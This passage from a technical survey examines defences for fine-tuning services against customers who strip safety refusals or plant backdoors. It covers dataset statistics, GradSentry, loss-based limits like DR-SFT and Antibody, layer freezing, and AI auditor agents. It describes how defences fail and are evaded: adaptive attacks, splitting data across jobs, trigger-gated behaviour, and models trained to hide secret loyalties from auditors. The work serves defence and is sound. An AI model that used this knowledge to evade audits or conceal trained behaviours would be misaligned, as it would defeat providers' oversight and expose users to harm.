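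In the experiment most useful for dataset-level checks, Tang and colleagues tested where the trait is stored by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models. A table of number frequencies is about the simplest feature a provider could compute, and here it contains evidence that even a very careful reader would miss. In OLMo models, however, only 5% to 36% of the transfer survived. Earlier work on larger chat models, including GPT-4.1 nano, found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so a frequency test would miss much of what those datasets teach.

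The traits in these two papers were mostly preferences for animals, which are very different from a willingness to give dangerous help. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how easily a customer could remove a model's refusals this way, though they are good evidence that reading a dataset is not enough.

### Scoring examples by their effect on training

A provider can also use the model itself to produce features, by computing how each example would change the weights. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The threat in this setting is an outsider who has slipped poisoned examples into an otherwise legitimate dataset.

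For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It uses only the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns internal activity into probabilities for the next token. The gradient is a large matrix, and GradSentry takes one eighth of its rows and columns and computes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure how strongly the matrix acts along different directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is their normalised entropy:

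$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. If four directions are equally strong and the rest negligible, it is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because each has to teach both the ordinary task and the hidden response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. GradSentry plots the scores of the whole dataset, looks for a peak at each end and removes the examples that score above the lowest point between them. If it finds no clear pair of peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

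The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, and four kinds of backdoor. One example in ten was poisoned. Without a defence, the backdoors worked in 50% to 99.5% of trials. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and backdoor, and the backdoors' success rate fell to zero. On datasets with no poison, it kept an average of 97% of the examples. It did worst on WebQA, a set of web search questions, where it removed about 11% of the clean dataset. In the poisoned versions, over 40% of the examples it removed were harmless.

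GradSentry mostly checks examples one at a time. Each score depends on one example and the base model. The other examples affect only the threshold, and they have no effect when the fixed threshold applies. The test task was also easier than the one fine-tuning providers face, because every poisoned answer contained the same invitation to click a malicious link, which a text filter could have found. Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and tried to disguise their examples. GradSentry still found every disguised example, but these attackers kept the same trigger and link.

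Two older methods in the comparison, CUBE and GraCeFul, examine the dataset as a whole by sorting examples into clusters and looking for a suspicious one. Both did well in some settings but became unreliable when poisoned examples were very rare or formed the majority. When more than half the data was poisoned, their average F1 scores fell to 50% or less, compared with 98.8% for GradSentry. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of removals that were correct. A malicious customer writes the entire dataset, so it may not contain a clean majority that would make the poisoned examples stand out.

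*DataShield* (2026) attributes the loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, which together make the model more compliant. Yet the defence scores each example separately by how strongly it pushes the model towards compliance, to find the worst ones. The sum of those scores would be a natural statistic for the whole dataset, because many small pushes towards compliance add up even if no single example stands out.

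### What counts as normal data

A sum or an average is useful only if the provider knows what value to expect from an honest customer. Gao and colleagues had an exact reference because Meta had published the original models. A fine-tuning provider has nothing comparable, since customers pay for fine-tuning to make a model do something unusual, such as answering in a company's own format or in a language with few speakers. Nearly every upload really does differ from the average one, so a two-sample test would flag nearly all of them, with more certainty for larger uploads.

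The scores at the start of this section assumed that every honest dataset has the same expected average. Suppose instead that honest customers' expected averages have a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker's shift of 0.05 is then a quarter of that standard deviation. For a test based on the average score, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most about 10 percentage points, even with a million examples, because more data reduces the noise within a dataset but not the differences between customers.

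A partial remedy is to flag only large departures. Statisticians call this tolerant testing, and Canonne notes that it typically needs much more data than a test for exact equality. The provider would also have to decide how large a harmless departure can be, and a successful attack may require a smaller departure than many harmless ones.

The provider could use a narrower reference, such as comparing a legal firm's upload only with those of other legal firms, but it may have only a handful of them. To measure a false positive rate of 1%, it needs hundreds of honest datasets of the same kind, because each dataset counts as one observation. A customer's own earlier uploads are a closer match, but new customers have none, and a malicious customer controls what goes into them. Privacy terms may also prevent the provider from keeping old datasets for comparison.

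The provider could instead give the customer's prompts to the base model and use its answers as the reference to compare the customer's answers with. This works for any customer and requires no stored data. But the attack by Davies and colleagues uses answers the base model was reasonably likely to give, whereas an honest customer often wants answers it would not give. The attack could therefore be closer to the reference than most legitimate jobs. A test for unusual data would flag the wrong customers, so the provider needs features specific to harm.

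Even a good test would produce many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 job in 1,000 is an attack, and a test catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs. Among 100,000 jobs, it would flag 90 attacks and 999 honest jobs. A provider could use such a test to select jobs for closer inspection, but could hardly use it to reject flagged jobs automatically.

### Evidence spread over several jobs

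An attacker can also split the examples across several datasets so that each one contains less evidence. In the opening example, the average over 10,000 examples was five standard deviations above normal. If the attacker split them into ten jobs of 1,000, each job's average would be only about 1.6 standard deviations above normal. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune a tuned model again, so such jobs can build on one another. The provider can test the data from all of a model's successive versions together if it keeps the data or at least the statistics. Jobs under different accounts are harder to combine, because the provider first has to find out that they belong together.

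Combining data from many sources weakens the mathematical guarantees, which usually require independent draws from one distribution. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) examines how to test whether the average of several distributions is uniform when each example comes from a different one. With 10,000 categories and a distance of 0.25 from uniform, the usual formula gives about 1,600 examples, up to a constant. If every example has its own source, even 5,000 are not enough for a reliable answer.

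A tester who sees only one example from each source can't always tell whether the sources' average distribution is uniform. If 5,000 sources each always produce one category of their own, the average covers only 5,000 of 10,000 categories. If each source instead chooses at random between two categories of its own, the average is uniform over all 10,000. In both cases, the tester sees 5,000 different categories once each. Two examples per source largely solve the problem, because a source with only one category must produce it twice. However, Garg and colleagues proved that the tester then has to know which examples share a source. A provider that pools many small jobs should therefore record which job each example came from.

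These assumptions hold even less well when an attacker writes the examples by hand. The examples need not be random draws from any distribution, and an attacker who knows which features the provider measures can adjust the whole dataset until its statistics look normal. If the provider has a sound reference, it can still control how often it flags honest customers, but it can no longer use the sample-size formulas to predict how many attacks it will catch.

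### The missing evaluation

No published study appears to have evaluated a statistical dataset-level test on fine-tuning attacks whose examples all pass individual checks. The evaluations of GradSentry and competing methods used poisoned examples with an obvious harmful link, and the results on sample size concern idealised distributions.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* describes a collection of attacks made of individually harmless examples, including one in which only 1% of the data served the attack. The researchers trained GPT models on these attacks through OpenAI's service and confirmed that each one worked. The collection also has difficult harmless datasets, such as some in languages with little training data. The researchers used it to evaluate an AI agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs. The same attacks could help evaluate a statistical test, but setting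 its threshold would require many more honest datasets.

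## Limiting what a training run can change

A provider that cannot tell an attacker's dataset from an honest one can still limit what either does to the model, because the provider chooses the loss function and which weights may change. If a limit held for every possible dataset, the provider would not need to know which customers are malicious.

The methods that researchers have published so far are weaker than that. They discourage harmful changes without ruling them out.

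### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

One way to preserve refusals is to penalise the tuned model for departing from the base model. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the base model, or reference. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the tuned model often gives answers that are rare under the base model. The provider adds λ times the divergence to the training loss. A larger λ penalises change more heavily but doesn't limit how far the model can move, so a dataset that pushes the model strongly enough in one direction can outweigh the penalty.

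A uniform penalty also slows down honest customers' training. The method in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) therefore varies the penalty within each answer. A safety classifier scores the answer as it unfolds, and each stretch of text gets a value V between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer is safe so far. With ℓ for the ordinary loss, the loss for each token is

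$$V\,\ell+(1-V)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Safe passages train the model normally, and unsafe ones mostly pull it back towards the base model. Scoring by passage helps because filters that score whole examples are easy to evade. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, disguising harmful examples raised one filter's miss rate from 3% to 34%, and the resulting model's safety score fell from 79% to 15%.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, replaced the classifier with two reference models. One, π_p, is a well-behaved model. The other, π_n, is a copy that they trained on harmful data until its refusals broke down. The two give similar probabilities to harmless text, but harmful text is much more probable under π_n. Their method, DR-SFT (dual-reference supervised fine-tuning), turns this difference into a number η for each token:

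$$\eta=1-4\min\!\left(\tfrac12,\ \frac{\pi_p}{\pi_p+\pi_n}\right)$$

The loss for the token is then

$$-\frac1\beta\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_p-\eta\,r_n)\big),\qquad r_p=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_p},\quad r_n=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_n}$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a small constant. If both references give the token the same probability, η is −1 and the training step is almost the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the token is far more probable under π_n, η is close to 1 and the step shrinks to almost nothing. For a token with probability 0.01 under π_p and 0.19 under π_n, η is 0.8, and the token has about a tenth of its usual effect.

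The constant β controls how much the tuned model's distance from the references affects training. An and colleagues set it to 0.001, which is so small that the distance hardly matters. In practice, DR-SFT therefore filters tokens but does not limit how far the remaining tokens can move the model.

An and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker uses a kind of harm missing from π_n's training, the contrast between the two references may be too weak for the filter to find the harmful tokens. The attack by Davies and colleagues would probably also evade the filter, because every example in it is harmless and ordinary. Both references would give these examples similar probabilities, so the model would train on them at nearly full strength.

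The tests of DR-SFT used an attack that hides harmful material from filters, combined with grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. DR-SFT greatly reduced the share of harmful test requests that succeeded. It also worked well on datasets of openly harmful examples, and on one of these it cut the success rate from 88–95% to 2–4% on three models. It did much worse when the hidden material came with dialogue summaries instead of maths, with 41–75% of harmful requests still succeeding.

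### Giving suspicious examples less weight

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use the model's own tendency to refuse to decide how much each training example should count. For example i, with prompt xᵢ and answer yᵢ, they compute a score

$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}$$

where y_r is a generic refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". A model that still refuses dangerous requests gives the refusal a relatively high probability when the prompt is harmful, so harmful examples tend to score low. The scores then become weights within each batch of B examples:

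$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The batch's loss is the sum of wᵢℓᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of example i and ℓᵢ is its ordinary loss. With τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, an example that scores 5 points lower than another gets about 1/148 of the other's weight. The provider recomputes the weights at every step. In the tests, scores for harmless examples rose as the model learned the task, while scores for harmful ones stayed low.

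The weights in each batch add up to 1. A few harmful examples among many harmless ones get almost none of the weight. But if all 16 examples in a batch are harmful and score about the same, each gets about 1/16, as in ordinary training. The weighting would therefore do little against a customer who uploads only harmful examples. Nguyen and colleagues tested datasets in which up to 25% of the examples were harmful.

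Antibody also prepares the base model so that harmful examples cause smaller updates. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, led to harmful answers on 23.9% of test prompts. Preparing the model reduced this to 13.0%, and adding the weighting reduced it to 4.4%. Changing the preparation to strengthen refusals reduced it further to 1.2%. The weighting lowered maths accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, still above the 10.9% from ordinary fine-tuning.

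### Steering attention

DR-SFT and Antibody both have to recognise harmful material in the customer's data. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a penalty that the provider computes from its own examples.

Their method concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink. For each head h, let α_h be the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink. Liu and colleagues measure α_h on harmful answers and on refusals to harmful prompts, and call the difference d_h the sink divergence:

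$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful})-\alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

The training loss is then

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max(0,d_h)$$

where L is the ordinary loss on the customer's data and H is the number of heads. The penalty pushes every head towards paying the sink no more attention on harmful answers than on refusals.

The link between this pattern and harmfulness is mainly a correlation. In one series of runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of heads with positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580, of 1,024 heads in total, as the harmful share of the data went from zero to a half. Liu and colleagues also switched off heads of each kind and saw harmfulness change, which is better evidence that these heads matter but does not show that a model can become harmful only through them.

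Surgery is also sensitive to the learning rate. At ten times the default rate, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.9% to 23.3%, and maths accuracy fell from 68.5% to 6.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning at that rate lowered accuracy nearly as much, so an attacker might not want the resulting model. Even so, a provider that relies on Surgery should probably not let customers choose the rate freely.

The table compares each defence with ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K problems mixed with harmful material. Harmful examples made up 20% of the mix for Antibody and 10% for Surgery, while every example in the DR-SFT tests contained some harmful material. The papers used different test prompts and graders, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

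| Defence | Model | Harmful answers: ordinary → defended | Maths accuracy: ordinary → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-SFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2% → 1.3% | 40.6% → 38.1% |
| DR-SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2% → 33.3% | 76.1% → 74.4% |
| DR-SFT | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% → 42.0% | 63.4% → 64.5% |
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Antibody | Qwen-2-7B | 14.5% → 0.6% | 64.7% → 67.3% |
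| Antibody | Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% → 0.9% | 56.7% → 57.4% |
| Surgery | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.6% → 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% |
| Surgery | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 27.3% → 8.2% | 77.0% → 77.1% |
| Surgery | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 27.3% → 11.3% | 90.7% → 89.7% |

These are good results against the attacks tested, with little loss of accuracy. But the main experiments in all three papers lack an adaptive attack, meaning one designed by someone who knows the defence. Results can also be worse when other researchers run the tests. *Shape it Up!* reports large safety gains with no loss of capability, but when Liu and colleagues ran the same method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 16.8% of answers were harmful and maths accuracy was 57.1%, below the 64.7% from ordinary fine-tuning.

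### Freezing layers, and where the damage goes

A provider can also prevent training from changing some weights at all. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and several studies have traced refusal to particular layers. The provider can freeze those layers and keep the same loss function, so that training updates only the weights in the remaining layers. Unlike a penalty, freezing guarantees that the weights in those layers stay the same, whatever the dataset contains.

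Work from October 2026 suggests that freezing layers does not protect a model's refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on harmful examples, which removed their refusals. They then copied each original model's internal activity into its damaged version, one layer at a time, to find the shallowest layer at which refusal returned. Next, they froze every layer up to that depth in a fresh copy of the original and repeated the attack on the layers above.

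In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this meant freezing 18 of 32 layers. Before training on 100 harmful examples, the model refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it refused at most 1%, with or without the freeze. None of the six models refused more than 4%. When Lee and colleagues searched the newly damaged Llama model for the depth at which refusal returned, it had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, so the attack had produced the same behaviour in a different way.

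SPPFT, a method published in 2025, freezes the layers it identifies as important for safety. Its designers tested it on backdoors and ordinary instruction data. When other researchers fine-tuned four models protected this way on openly harmful examples, the models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, compared with more than 92% before the attack. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

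Freezing the layers still had some benefit. A separate safety classifier rated fewer answers as unsafe, in part because many answers contained legal or ethical warnings. Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. The Llama model kept refusing harmful requests after training on 10 harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5 of the 100 examples in a mixed dataset were harmful, the refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned its task. With 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing could therefore help a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can include more.

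Freezing all but the last one or two layers did not reliably preserve refusals either. Four of the six models still lost nearly all their refusals, while the two OLMo models kept between 33% and 96%.

Some providers may prefer to undo part of the change after training. Lee and colleagues removed the two directions with the largest singular values from the weight update and restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training for eight epochs instead of three reduced the recovered refusal rate to 35% of its normal level, and an attacker who knew about the repair reduced it to zero.

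SafeLoRA, an older method, compares an aligned model with an unaligned one to derive a set of directions, then keeps the part of the update that fits them. Lee and colleagues tested a similar projection and found that it worked no better against adaptive attacks than shrinking the whole update by a matching amount. SafeLoRA can also make models worse for honest customers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that it made Llama models safer on all four training datasets but consistently less capable. On one dataset, it left a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters both less safe and less accurate than ordinary LoRA did.

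### What a strict limit would guarantee

Damage can move between layers because the provider restricts the weights rather than the behaviour, which is what matters. Suppose instead that the provider could guarantee that the tuned model's KL divergence from the base model is at most ε on every prompt.

For a given prompt, let b be the probability that the base model's answer is harmful, and a the same probability for the tuned model. Sorting all possible answers into just two groups, harmful and harmless, cannot increase the divergence, so

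$$a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is always at least 2(a − b)². Rearranging gives

$$a-b\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

This is Pinsker's inequality, which *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, derives in full. With ε = 0.02, the probability of a harmful answer can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the base model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the tuned model does so at most 11% of the time. Solving the two-group inequality directly gives a tighter limit of about 3.6%.

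The argument holds for any set of answers and any dataset, so the provider does not have to recognise or define harm. The limit would therefore defend against every fine-tuning attack, including those whose individual answers look harmless. Suppose the base model's answer gives no information about which of four options is correct, while the tuned model's answer always identifies the correct one. The average divergence must then be at least log 4 (about 1.39), roughly 70 times the limit.

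The guarantee weakens as the customer asks more questions, because the divergences of independent answers add up. Over 50 answers, the total can reach 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the probability that at least one answer is harmful can then rise by up to √(1/2), or about 0.71. At 100 answers, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

### Why useful fine-tuning breaks the limit

The limit applies equally to changes that customers want. Suppose a company wants answers in its own report format, which the base model uses 1% of the time. With ε = 0.02, the tuned model could use it at most 3.6% of the time, by the same calculation as for harmful answers. Using the format 99% of the time would require a divergence of at least 4.5. But at ε = 2 or above, Pinsker's bound on harmful answers is 1 or more, so a limit loose enough for this customer guarantees almost nothing about harmful answers.

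The provider could set different limits for different prompts. *Learning to Stay Safe* describes its training method in these terms: each prompt x has its own divergence budget ε(x), which is small for risky prompts and larger for safe ones. The loss for an example becomes

$$\alpha(x)\,\ell+\beta(x)\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where β(x) is relatively large if the prompt seems risky. This lets the company train its report format while the model stays close to the base model on questions about explosives. But the provider must again judge each prompt separately, and an attacker would look for harmful uses of prompts that seem safe.

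A more basic problem is that training can measure the divergence only on some prompts, but every update also changes the model's behaviour on others. *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that its analysis does not show that safe behaviour carries over to a different set of prompts. *Shape it Up!* proves a bound only on average harmfulness over a distribution of prompts. Suppose a tuned model matches the base model on 99.9% of prompts. On the rest, it always gives a harmful answer, while the base model did so 1% of the time. The tuned model's average divergence can be as low as 0.0046, well below 0.02, yet an attacker who knows those prompts gets a harmful answer every time.

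Experiments suggest that a model can satisfy such a constraint and still lose its refusals. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) tested a defence that keeps the first few tokens of each training answer close to the original model's. An attack using only harmless questions and answers still succeeded 92.11% of the time on Llama-2-7B. The paper's main explanation is that some of the training answers already matched the original model's, so the defence had little to constrain.

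The provider could enforce the limit while the model is in use, by running the base model alongside the tuned one and adjusting the tuned model's probabilities whenever they drift too far from the base model's. This would cover every prompt a customer sends. But the customer would be paying for a model that behaves almost exactly like the base model.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed two ways of balancing safety and task performance. In one, the provider mixes in safety examples and minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on those examples. The upper bound on the harm to task performance grows with λ and with how often the safety data and the customer's data give different answers to the same prompts. The bound is zero if the two sets share no prompts.

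In the other, the provider keeps the weights within a distance ε₂ of the base model's weights θ_s:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_s\|\le\varepsilon_2$$

The loss on safety data can then rise by at most L_sε₂, where L_s measures how quickly that loss changes near the original weights. This bound holds for any customer dataset, but the provider needs to know L_s, and the bound covers only the average loss over safety prompts. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, restricting the weights reduced what the model could learn by more than mixing in safety data did.

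The theorems give upper limits on how much safety or performance a provider loses. Despite the paper's title, they do not prove that every method must sacrifice one for the other. The experiments used Orca, a collection of general instructions, as the "safety" data, so they measured how well the model kept its earlier training rather than whether it still refused harmful requests.

### Guarantees for a few bad records

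Fundamental defences do exist for an honest customer whose dataset a stranger has partly poisoned. The usual method is to divide the dataset into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. An altered record can affect only the model trained on its part. If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, no change to k records can alter the result as long as

$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

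With 100 models and a vote of 70 to 30, no set of 19 changes can alter the result, because each change can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up.

Text generation is harder than a single vote because each token affects those that follow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to sequences of tokens. They also calculated how many records an attacker must change to produce a particular harmful token or phrase. This number is often more useful than a guarantee that nothing changes, since many different wordings are equally harmless. They certified an AI agent's calls to other programs against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with practical backdoors, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. However, many models have to run for every answer.

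This protection fails when the customer is the attacker. The guarantee compares the result with what the models would have done on a clean version of the dataset, and a malicious customer's dataset has no clean version. If all 1,000 records teach harmful answers, each of the 100 models learns from harmful records, and all of them may vote for the harmful answer. The formula would then correctly guarantee that no 49 changes to the dataset could overturn that harmful answer.

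Differential privacy, which was developed to protect individuals' records in statistical databases, has the same problem. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy parameter unrelated to the KL limit above. For k records, the maximum factor is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten records can raise the probability of a harmful outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so a probability of 1% would stay below 3%.

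For 1,000 records, however, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which is no restriction because a probability can never exceed 1. To keep the whole dataset from more than doubling the probability of any outcome, the provider would need an ε of about 0.0007. An honest customer whose desired report format appears in 1% of the base model's answers could then expect it in at most 2% after training.

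## Auditing how the tuned model behaves

A provider can also wait until training finishes and test the tuned model as often as it likes before the customer gets access. Choosing the test prompts is hard, because a model that refuses every request in a standard test may answer the same requests under conditions that only the attacker knows.

### Fixed tests before deployment

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Microsoft tests tuned models the same way it tests its base models. Both companies tell the customer which categories of harm a rejected model failed. Honest customers can use this information to repair their data, but attackers can use it to work out what to change. Microsoft does not charge for the training run if the model fails, so an unsuccessful attempt costs an attacker little.

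Suppose a harmful behaviour appears on 1 in 1,000 of the prompts a test might include. A test with 330 prompts has a 72% chance of missing it (0.999³³⁰), and about 3,000 prompts would reduce that to 5%. But if the behaviour appears only after a phrase the attacker chose, ordinary prompts will practically never contain that phrase, so a longer test doesn't help.

A hidden behaviour can depend on the general content of a prompt, not only on a secret phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained one model to give sexist answers only when the prompt was openly racist. A test for sexism that used polite prompts would have missed this behaviour.

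Fixed tests are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores varied with the random seed used in training, even when the data and settings were the same. They also varied with the amount of randomness in the answers. A model near the threshold can therefore pass or fail by chance.

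Changes by the provider can have the same effect. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described training a model to turn questions about data into step-by-step plans. The model failed the safety tests. An earlier job that had passed also failed when the customer repeated it with the same data, seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

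### An auditor that reads the dataset

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini used the customer's dataset to decide what to ask. Their auditor is an AI agent, a language model that works in steps and can use tools. It has access to the dataset, the base model and the tuned model, but not to the models' weights. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, without special training.

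The auditor has six tools. It can read training examples one at a time. It can have a smaller model summarise the whole dataset, working through 100 examples at a time and copying out suspicious ones. It can ask both models the same question and compare their answers, and it can write and run Python programs. The other two tools are versions of HEx-PHI, a public benchmark of 330 harmful requests. The plain version sends the requests unchanged. The tailored version lets the auditor add an instruction, rewrite every request, or convert the answers before another model grades them.

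In one audit, the auditor suspected from the training data that a certain instruction would switch off the model's refusals. It ran the tailored benchmark with that instruction, and the tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of the requests, compared with 10% with an ordinary instruction. The base model gave no harmful answers even with the suspected instruction.

At the end of an audit, the auditor gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. In this case the score was 9. The provider sets a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as an attack.

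### Detection and false alarms

Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight attacks and five harmless jobs. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every job 20 times, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. Across all the sets of tools, they ran more than 1,400 audits.

Three of the attacks made the model answer harmful requests when a particular instruction came first, and a fourth did so when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Two made it answer harmful requests written in a code. The other two produced harmful behaviour well outside the subject of their training data. OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks each example separately, flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets. In the dataset where only 1% of the examples were part of the attack, it flagged some harmless examples and none of the harmful ones.

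The table gives the detection rate for each set of tools at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions, plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
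| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the above, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught each of the eight attacks in at least some of its audits. It did far better than the plain benchmark, which resembles the fixed tests that providers run, but an attacker who can try again would soon evade it.

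The false positive rates are uncertain because each comes from only 100 audits, so a rate of 1% means a single false positive. Even a set of tools with no false positives in 100 independent audits could have a true rate of up to about 3%. The audits also cover only five datasets, so they are weak evidence of the false positive rate across thousands of different customers.

### Why more tools did not always help

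The last two sets of tools in the table differ only in whether they include Python, yet at a 1% false positive rate the auditor detects 4.2% of attacks with one and 56.2% with the other. At a 5% false positive rate, the two are almost equal. This is probably because the scoring scale is coarse. A threshold of 9 meets the 1% target if only one harmless audit scores 9 or more, but if two do, the provider has to raise the threshold to 10, a score that the auditor apparently gave to few attacks. One or two audits could therefore account for most of the gap, so the table is poor evidence of how much Python helps. The auditor used Python to encode requests and decode answers, but sometimes only to pick random lines of the dataset to read.

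Giving the auditor more tools also raised the scores of some harmless jobs. An auditor that can tailor its questions finds more weaknesses in any model, and ordinary fine-tuning often adds some. One harmless job trained the model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. When the auditor disguised a request for ways to destroy property, the base model refused, but the tuned model produced a list that included arson and sabotage. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong auditor can get harmful answers from a harmless customer's model and treat this as a limitation of how they framed the problem.

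A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Another fine-tuning job trained the model to write insecure code for educational purposes, and Egler and colleagues concede that someone could use such a model to obtain working exploits. A dataset about proteins and disease received high scores because the auditor judged it to teach false medical information.

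Some of these false positives arise partly because the study counts a job as harmless if the dataset was not an attack, while the auditor mainly judges whether the model is dangerous. A provider might reasonably hold back the Alpaca model but have no grounds to ban the customer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also compares models before and after training, and makes clear that such a comparison cannot establish intent.

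Tools can also distract an auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to one country's interests, and trained them not to reveal these when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It had no access to the training data and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

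With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Access to a collection of ready-made test conversations lowered this to 30.9%, because the agent relied on them too much. In runs where it read summaries of these conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often. With another tool, which adjusted the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

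The agent also neglected useful tools and misread good evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the tools, the agent never used it. The most successful tools relied less on the agent's initiative because a second model automatically wrote many varied prompts. The best of these reached 58.0%. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained not to disclose it, using the more effective of two methods. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

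### Repeated audits, cost and attempts to mislead the auditor

Different audits can give the same job different scores, partly because an auditor may focus too much on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to another auditor, which could do its own investigation before setting the final score. When auditors could only inspect the dataset and question the two models, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. At 5% false positives, the gain was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%.

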